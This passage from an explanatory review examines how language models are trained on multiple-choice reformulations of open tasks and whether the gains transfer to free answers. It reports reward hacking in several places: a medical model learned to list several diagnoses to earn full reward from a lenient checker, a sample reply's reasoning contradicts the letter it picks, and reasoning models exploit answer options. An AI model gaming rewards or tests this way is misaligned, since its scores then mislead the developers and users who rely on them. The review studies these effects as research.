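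The science result is the largest gain but weaker evidence than the other two. It comes from a single multiple-choice benchmark, GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, so the gain of 3.48 points is about seven questions. The cybersecurity results have a similar problem. Training on converted web pages raised a four-billion-parameter model's average score from 74.55 to 78.99, but all three benchmarks were multiple choice, and over three quarters of the gain came from one of them.

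The comparison also changes both the format and the material of the questions, and science material was especially scarce in the old data. New problems in any checkable format might have helped. Separating the two effects takes an experiment that presents the same problems with and without answer options.

### Choosing between two replies

Golden Goose needs a text with a definite missing step, which a request for a poem or for advice doesn't have. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company Baidu, converts such requests into two-choice questions with a method called VMR-RLVR. The method starts from existing datasets in which each prompt comes with two replies, one marked as preferred. The model sees the prompt and both replies in random order, reasons about which is better, and answers A or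 B. It receives a reward of 1 for choosing the preferred reply and 0 otherwise. The researchers collected about 20,000 such questions and dropped those the model already got right more than 85% of the time.

One question is how to make a cup of herbal tea. Reply A is to boil water in a saucepan, add herbs and strain them out. Reply B is to use a teapot, with honey as a suggested addition. Zhang's team print a sample answer in which the model goes back and forth, concludes that A is better because it is simpler, and then answers B. The program checks only the letter, so it would reward this answer if B were the preferred reply in the dataset, even though the reasoning pointed to A.

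The usual way to train on open-ended prompts is with a reward model, a separate network trained on people's preferences to give any reply a score. VMR-RLVR also uses one, but only lightly. Training tries to maximise

J = E[V(a, c)] + α × E[R(y | x)]

In the first term, a is the option the model picks, c is the preferred one, and V is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. In the second term, R is the reward model's score for a reply y to an open prompt x. E is the average over many prompts and attempts. The weight α is 0.1, and the open prompts are a 5% sample of a larger set, roughly 1,000 prompts.

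### Why the second term is there

Zhang's team first tried multiple choice alone. They report that the model's reasoning on open-ended tasks improved substantially, but its responses became very short and stayed that way throughout training. They added the reward-model term to fix this.

This could happen because a complete answer to a multiple-choice question is one letter, so the reward never depends on whether the model can still write 600 good words. A student who expects multiple choice may neglect essay practice, but won't usually start writing extremely short essays. In RLVR, however, the reward changes the same network that has to write the essays.

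The published evidence for the collapse is weaker than the description suggests. The graph compares the length of answers to the training questions, where a short answer is correct, with the length of replies to open prompts from a model trained with a reward model. The graph alone can't show how much replies to open prompts shrank. But Zhang and colleagues thought the problem serious enough to change their method, and they leave a better remedy to future work.

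Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) later took a similar precaution in *From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis*. They made Golden Goose-style questions from medical and cybersecurity texts, some of them mixing English with Korean or another language. To keep the model from overfitting to the format, they combined these with ordinary mathematics, coding and instruction-following problems, and found training more stable than with the converted questions alone.

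### How much of the gain comes from multiple choice?

VMR-RLVR raised the average score of a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model over seven benchmarks from 32.66 to 40.76, while training with the reward model alone raised it to 37.47. The advantage of VMR-RLVR was 2.30 points on a smaller reasoning model and only 0.50 on a model that doesn't write out its reasoning before answering, where it scored higher on four of the seven benchmarks.

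These averages combine one benchmark scored out of 10 with others reported as percentages. Nearly half of the 3.29-point advantage on the larger model comes from AlpacaEval 2.0, where the score rose from 28.78 to 39.41. But VMR-RLVR led on all seven benchmarks, so the improvement doesn't depend on that one test.

The researchers also checked whether the preference data alone could explain the result. They trained the same model on the same pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. The DPO-trained model averaged only 33.77. Zhang's team suggest that it learned too much about the particular replies in the dataset, written by other people or models, while the model trained with VMR-RLVR learned to tell good replies from bad ones.

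This may be right, but the DPO run also lacked the reward-model term, which seems to matter a lot. The team ran VMR-RLVR twice on the larger model with the same multiple-choice questions but different small samples of open prompts. The average was 35.60 when the sample came from the preference datasets and 40.76 when it came from a more varied collection that included role-play and creative writing. That 5.16-point difference is larger than the method's whole advantage over reward-model training. The results table doesn't include runs with only the multiple-choice questions or only the small sample, so the share of the improvement due to the conversion is unknown.

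There is other evidence that a reward model can produce much of the gain. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts in each run, varying the prompts and the type of reward separately. The model won 29.9% of AlpacaEval comparisons after training on checkable mathematics and 35.1% after training on checkable questions from many subjects. After training on chat prompts with a reward model, it won 61.2%, and its mathematics scores were about as good. None of the runs used open-ended prompts converted into multiple choice, so the study doesn't test VMR-RLVR directly, but it makes it plausible that a small amount of reward-model training on varied prompts accounts for a good part of the gain.

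### Whose preference is the right answer?

In a Golden Goose question, the right answer is what the original author wrote, and GPT-5 labels the alternatives as wrong. Forum solutions are sometimes incomplete, but whether an answer correctly fills in a missing proof step usually doesn't depend on who reads it.

The herbal tea question has no inarguably correct answer, so it wouldn't meet the architects' board's standard. The "correct" reply is the one that some person or model preferred when the dataset was made. A program can check perfectly whether the model chose that reply's letter, but the label is still a matter of taste. The conversion also discards how strong the preference was. The program gives the same 1 or 0 whether 55% or 99% of people would choose the reply with honey.

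The annotator instructions in the Baidu paper's appendix show how specific such tastes can be. They favour clear structure, a hierarchy of headings and more information ("the more, the better"). Someone who wanted a quick answer might prefer the other reply. Zhang and colleagues warn that their method can amplify the cultural norms in preference data and favour particular styles, viewpoints or dialects.

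The evaluation has the same weakness. Five of the seven benchmarks rely on a language model to judge the replies. If the judges share the preferences recorded in the training data, a model can score higher by matching those preferences without becoming more useful to most people. Judges also often favour long replies, so the researchers checked that VMR-RLVR's replies were about as long as those from reward-model training. That rules out length bias but not other biases, such as a preference for headings.

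### Catching the writer with the damaged prompt

Some developers keep the open-ended task and write down what counts as success. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) have a model build small web applications. An application scores 0 if its code is invalid and 0.1 if it fails to run. Otherwise it scores between 0.2 and 1, depending on how many listed requirements it meets. As in the architects' old exam, a serious fault found in an early check can keep the score low however good the rest of the work is.

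*From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a less direct method called SpyRL, which is based on a party game. Five players, all run by language models, write a story from the same prompt, but one player, the spy, has part of the prompt hidden. Each player then reads all five stories and votes for the one it thinks the spy wrote. Because the program chose the spy, it can check every vote. Players also lose reward for attracting votes, which pushes them to write stories that don't seem to come from an incomplete prompt.

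Suppose three players vote for the spy and two ordinary writers get one vote each. With both of the method's weights set to 1, the spy scores −2.5, those two writers score 0.125 each, and the two writers with no votes score 1.125 each. The scores add up to zero, so a player gains only by looking better than the others. Because the spy starts at a disadvantage, the algorithm then compares each score with the usual score for that role.

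Wang's team call these rewards self-verifiable, but only the votes can be checked against a right answer. A writer's reward depends on the judgment of the voters, who are instructed to look for stories that are shallow, poorly constructed or unoriginal. SpyRL therefore needs no preference dataset, but someone still had to decide what makes a story good.

Unlike the Baidu study, this one had people judge the results. Ten doctoral students ranked stories for 400 prompts without knowing which model had written them. They preferred SpyRL's story to the untrained model's 80% of the time on one benchmark and 85% on the other. GPT-4o, the main automatic judge, mostly agreed with them. When it chose SpyRL's story over a rival's, the students agreed 91% of the time. But the students preferred SpyRL's story in about 78% of all comparisons, so a judge that always chose it would have agreed with them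 nearly as often.

SpyRL performed about as well as training in which GPT-4o scored each story against a rubric, winning 48.9% and 48.2% of comparisons on the two benchmarks. It also avoided about $900 in GPT-4o fees.

The kind of task also mattered. Wang and colleagues tested models trained on two versions of the game on creative writing. GPT-4o preferred the model trained on summarising to the untrained model 59.1% of the time. It preferred the model trained on mathematics only 40.9% of the time, so that training had made the model's writing worse. Votes were equally checkable in both versions, so the difference probably came from what the players practised. Solving equations involves little of the organising of prose that summarising a report requires.

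## Does a model trained on multiple choice do better when there are no options?

A model trained on multiple choice sometimes does better when there are no options, but usually by much less than its multiple-choice scores suggest. The most direct evidence comes from studies that train a model on one question format and test it on another. These studies have mostly used small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and questions with written answers of a few words.

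### From options to free answers in medicine

In *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of answering medical questions: picking an option, giving one short answer, or giving a ranked list of possible answers. They used a language model to rewrite multiple-choice questions so that the questions made sense without options. They then trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each format. The table gives average accuracy over four benchmarks. A language model judged the answers given without options, and a list counted as correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in it.

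| Training | Multiple choice | Free answer | List |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 43.2% | 40.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on multiple choice | 39.3% | 46.3% | 40.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on free answers | 36.8% | 25.2% | 3.6% |
| Imitating worked solutions to multiple choice | 39.6% | 48.0% | 57.7% |

Reinforcement learning on multiple choice raised the multiple-choice score by 26 points, the free-answer score by 3 and the list score by almost nothing. Much of the 26-point gain probably came from learning to reply in the required form. Asking the untrained model to reason before answering alone raised its multiple-choice score to 31.2%, and training on free answers raised the multiple-choice score nearly as much as training on multiple choice did. The 3-point rise on free answers is a better guide to how much medical skill the model gained.

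Training on a stronger model's worked solutions transferred better, perhaps because a solution contains a lot of medical information besides the final answer letter. The 57.7% for lists is less impressive than it looks, since that model's lists averaged 142 items, many of them repeats.

Another team's model, AlphaMed, was also trained on these multiple-choice questions with reinforcement learning. It scored 40.5% with options but only 9.5% on free answers. Taveekitworachai and colleagues suggest that it may have trained for too long, or lacked a reward for formatting its answers correctly. But when they trained their own model for longer, or removed that reward, its performance hardly changed. AlphaMed hadn't permanently lost the ability to answer freely, because further training on free answers raised its free-answer score to 38.4%.

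The model trained on free answers did worse on free answers than the untrained one. During training, the checking program gave full reward if the correct answer appeared anywhere in the reply, so the model learned to give several answers. If the right diagnosis was Crohn's disease, for example, "Crohn's disease, ulcerative colitis, coeliac disease" would have earned full reward. The judges in the final test had instructions to penalise this. Removing the options stopped the model from guessing among them, but it could still guess by listing several answers.

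### Training on several formats at once

For Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, the remedy was to practise more than one format. They rewrote 11,842 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks as true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions, with three wordings in each format. A model had to get at least two of the three right to pass a question in that format. They used supervised training, which teaches a model to reproduce given answers, and not reinforcement learning. These are the results for GLM4-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model:

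| Training | Multiple choice | True/false | Fill in the blank | Open | Passed in all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 62.6% | 24.8% | 26.6% | 12.1% |
| Multiple choice only | 53.2% | 63.5% | 22.6% | 26.6% | 12.1% |
| 30% of questions in all formats | 51.6% | 73.9% | 28.0% | 30.7% | 17.0% |
| All questions in all formats | 52.7% | 77.5% | 32.5% | 34.2% | 19.6% |

The run with only multiple choice and the run with 30% of questions in all formats used the same number of training examples. Training only on multiple choice improved multiple-choice accuracy by 5.5 points but did not improve accuracy on open answers. The mixed training improved multiple-choice accuracy by 1.6 points less, but it improved open-answer accuracy by 4.1 points. The pattern was much the same for Llama-3.1-8B.

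The mixed training included open questions, so the gain on open answers isn't transfer from multiple choice. The more useful finding is that a little practice in other formats helps a lot. Rewriting just 10% of the questions in other formats raised the share that GLM4-9B passed in all four formats from 12.1% to about 16%.

Most of this benefit may be limited to similar questions. On open questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a separate benchmark, GLM4-9B scored 23.4% before this training, 24.6% after full mixed training and 22.3% after training on multiple choice alone. Model size also helped, with a 32-billion-parameter version passing 26.0% of the questions in all four formats before any of this training.

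### Learning to choose from a particular number of options

Skill at multiple choice doesn't fully transfer even to other multiple-choice questions. In *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026) took questions with ten options and randomly removed distractors to make versions with eight, six, four and two. For each of two models, they trained one copy on each of the five versions and tested every copy on all five.

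Llama-3.1-8B always did best when the number of options in training matched the number in the test. On two-option questions, the copy trained with two options scored 80.3% and the copy trained with ten scored 77.0%. On ten-option questions, the copy trained with two scored 52.4% and the copy trained with ten scored 58.6%. Qwen2-7B mostly followed the same pattern.

Guo and colleagues think the models overfit to the number of choices. With two options, a model only has to find a fault in one, but with ten, ruling out one still leaves nine. When the models wrote extra distractors to bring the two-option training questions back up to ten options, Llama recovered most of the loss and Qwen2 recovered all of it. This fix works when the final test has a known number of options. But a developer who converts open-ended tasks into multiple choice wants the model to perform well without options, and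 adding distractors can't reproduce that condition.

More options do make the reward more accurate. The researchers model the chance that an attempt with flawed reasoning still earns a reward as

chance = (1 − λ) × s + λ ÷ n

Here n is the number of options, λ is the weight on blind guessing, and s is how strongly something other than sound reasoning, such as weak distractors, leads the model to favour the right option. Suppose λ is 0.5 and s is 0.3. With two options, the chance is 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.40. With ten, it is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20. In a check of real responses, the share with a right answer but flawed reasoning fell from 24.1% with two options to 9.5% with ten.

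The quality of the distractors mattered too: training with weak ones led to lower scores, though the strongest were hardly better than random ones. Guo and colleagues measured a distractor's strength by how many of a model's wrong answers it attracted. They trained Qwen2-7B on two-option questions and tested it on ten-option ones. It scored 46.7% after training with a random distractor, 47.0% with the strongest and 39.9% with the weakest.

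The team then developed a method that repeatedly replaces a question's weakest distractor. On medical questions it gave higher average scores than removing the options and training on short answers. But this is weak evidence about free answers, because four of the five benchmarks were multiple choice, which favours a method that keeps the options. The fifth, PubMedQA, has no lettered options, but its answers are only yes, no or maybe. On that benchmark, the new method beat short-answer training with Qwen2-7B and lost to it with Llama.

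### What models get from the options

Apart from any effect of training, options can raise a model's score a great deal. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, varying whether and when the models saw the options. It measured how much the options helped beyond allowing lucky guesses. For example, a model that gets 60% without options should get 70% with four options if it guesses blindly on the questions it can't answer. If it gets 90%, the options added another 20 points.

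Nearly every model scored above this allowance for guessing when it could reason with the options in view. Raman and colleagues report raw gaps of 30 to 40 points between scores with and without options for models with more than about 50 billion parameters, and larger gaps for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Gaps this large can't hold for all the strongest models, because OpenAI's o3 scored 77.3% without options and could have gained at most 22.7 points. A program graded the free answers by fixed rules, so some of the gap may come from correct answers that it failed to recognise.

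It made a large difference whether models saw the options before or after reasoning. When they reasoned first, then saw the options and had to reply at once with a single letter, their multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to their performance without options. The models' advantage on multiple choice therefore seems to come mainly from reasoning about the options. Picking the option closest to their own wrong answer explains only part of it. Reasoning models did this in about 23% of the cases where they were right with options and wrong without.

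The researchers also tested how well models could answer from the options alone. One version of Qwen3 beat chance by 13 points. When "none of the above" sometimes replaced the right answer, reasoning models' lead over other models on this task shrank from 12.6 points to 5.3. The reasoning models chose "none of the above" 56% of the time, although it was right only 25% of the time, apparently because they treated the task as a trick.

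Researchers can run a similar test on video questions by removing the video. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) found in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* that Gemini 3.6 Flash kept about half of its multiple-choice accuracy on six benchmarks without the video. That figure overstates the problem, because a model would get some questions right by guessing. On EgoSchema, the model scored 80.6% with the video and 47.6% without it, while guessing would score 20%. It therefore kept 27.6 of its 60.6 points above chance, or about 45%. Across the six benchmarks, it kept an average of 29% of its above-chance accuracy, and the lowest share was 12%.

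The same study also shows that scores on open answers depend heavily on how they are graded. On EgoSchema, two language models acting as judges accepted only 22.6% and 30.2% of Gemini's open answers. When another model matched the same answers to the closest option, it picked the correct option for 73.9% of them. Matching can be too generous, because a vague answer may still be closest to the right option. But most of the apparent gap between the formats on this benchmark came from how strictly the judges graded.

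Piercy and colleagues also tested three systems that search a video step by step. They showed each system the answer options only after it had finished searching. Scores were within 3.4 points of those on ordinary multiple choice in all 18 combinations of system and benchmark. So the options did little to help the systems find evidence and mostly helped them choose an answer.

Options help most when an answer is easier to recognise than to produce. In *LongAudioSpan*, Huang, Chu and colleagues (2026) asked models each question about recordings of ten minutes to over two hours both with and without options. Asked when the first customer testimonial begins, all five leading models picked 08:12 from four options. Without the options, they answered 04:55, 08:44, 01:14, 08:31 and 05:28.

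Across all the matched questions, open answers averaged 53.8 out of 100 where the model had picked the right option and 34.1 where it hadn't. Huang and colleagues found an AUC of 0.65. This is the chance that the open answer scores higher on a random question where the model picked the right option than on a random one where it didn't, with ties counting as half. The AUC would be 0.5 if multiple-choice success didn't predict the quality of the open answer at all, and 1 if it separated good answers from bad ones perfectly. Part of the shortfall from 1 must be noise, since each question has only one multiple-choice response, which may be a lucky guess, and one judged open answer.

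The options sometimes misled the models. On a question about summarising a recording, all five gave the right answer in their own words, but four then chose a more dramatic wrong option. More often, a model clearly succeeded only with options, which happened in 19% of cases, compared with 6% where it clearly succeeded only without them.

### Educators' rules for writing questions

Some of these differences come from badly written questions, a problem that exam boards have worked on for decades. BenchMarker, the project that found new flaws in MMLU-Pro, applies their experience to AI benchmarks. A language model checks each question against 19 item-writing rules from education. For example, the right option shouldn't stand out as the longest, and only one option should be correct. The tool also looks for questions that are available online, which a model may have memorised, and for options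 that give the answer away. Balepur and colleagues found that questions available online tended to raise models' scores, while badly written ones tended to lower scores and change the models' rankings.

Educators' rules for writing tests usually discourage "none of the above" as an option, because choosing it only shows that someone can reject wrong answers. But the option is still useful to researchers who want to know how much a model relies on the right answer being listed.

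A tool like this can't replace checking the answers. In a study by Piercy and colleagues, human reviewers corrected 20.5% of the answer key for LVBench, a widely used video benchmark. Such errors do more harm in training than in a test, because they reward the wrong answer every time instead of only distorting a score. Generated distractors can also cause right answers to be marked wrong. When Guo and colleagues replaced the distractors on 5,000 medical questions, an automatic check caught 222 questions where a model had proposed an option that meant the same as the right answer, such as thiamine for vitamin B1.

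### How two formats can agree and then diverge

The clearest case of multiple-choice and written-answer results diverging involves no training. Developers often shrink a model by pruning it, or deleting the weights that seem to matter least, and then use a multiple-choice benchmark to confirm that it still works. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B and tested the pruned model on questions about short passages in nine languages.

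Multiple-choice accuracy fell only from 90.0% to 86.8%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model lost 3.2 of its 65 points above chance, a fraction of 0.05. On a similarly normalised measure, accuracy fell by 0.21 on open questions and by 0.10 when the model had to write its answer but could see the four options.

The researchers then looked only at questions that the original model had answered correctly in both formats. After pruning, the model could still pick the right answer but no longer produce it on 28% of them (12% in English and 39% in Swahili). The share was higher in two other models, at 39% for Mistral-7B and 50% for Phi-3-mini. Making the distractors more confusing made almost no difference.

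One question was when the Azores were discovered. The original model wrote "Around 1427" and the pruned one wrote "the 15th century". The researchers count the second answer as wrong, but it is vaguer, not false, so some of the failures they count are milder than others.

After pruning, most of the right answers were still among the model's possible replies but ranked lower. On questions where the model could still pick the correct answer from options but could no longer write it, the first piece of that answer typically ranked third or fourth among the possible next words. When the researchers drew ten replies at random for each question, the right answer appeared for 56.3% of questions, compared with 57.0% before pruning. Showing the model one worked example cut the loss on open questions in Swahili from 23.5 points to 5.5. Smaller Qwen3 models, however, also lost the ability to pick the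 correct answer.

A model's results on the two formats may therefore stop agreeing when the model is changed. The high correlations among AP students may likewise depend on their having prepared for both formats. Unlike pruning, reinforcement learning on multiple choice changes the model specifically to raise one of the two scores, so there is even less reason to assume that the other will rise too. AlphaMed's scores of 40.5% and 9.5% are an extreme example of the gap that can result.

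The pruning results also suggest that a little training on open questions may close a gap between formats if the model still has the answer but no longer ranks it first. This fits the gains that Liu and colleagues got from rewriting a tenth of their questions. Such training wouldn't help a model that had never learned to produce the answer.

### Long work judged by experts

The better evidence of real transfer consists of small gains on tasks with short or checkable answers. One is the 3-point gain on free-form medical answers. Golden Goose's gains in mathematics and coding also count, unless they came from the new material. The effect of the number of options looks more like skill at the multiple-choice format, as do the gains from multiple-choice training that left open answers unchanged.

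None of these experiments trained a model on multiple choice and then had experts judge long open-ended work. Their "free answers" are usually a diagnosis, a term or a date. Someone writing a treatment plan for a patient with three illnesses has to decide what to treat first and what to leave out, and work out how the drugs interact. A model could improve at naming diagnoses without getting better at writing such a plan.

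To test this well, researchers would train copies of one model on the same material, one with options, one without and one with a mixture. Specialists would then rank the copies' plans without knowing which copy wrote which. They would also have to rank plans from the model from before this training, because it may already write good plans and the training could make them worse. The researchers would need to repeat the ranking at several points during training, because a model might improve in both formats at first, while it is learning the medicine, and later improve only on multiple choice.
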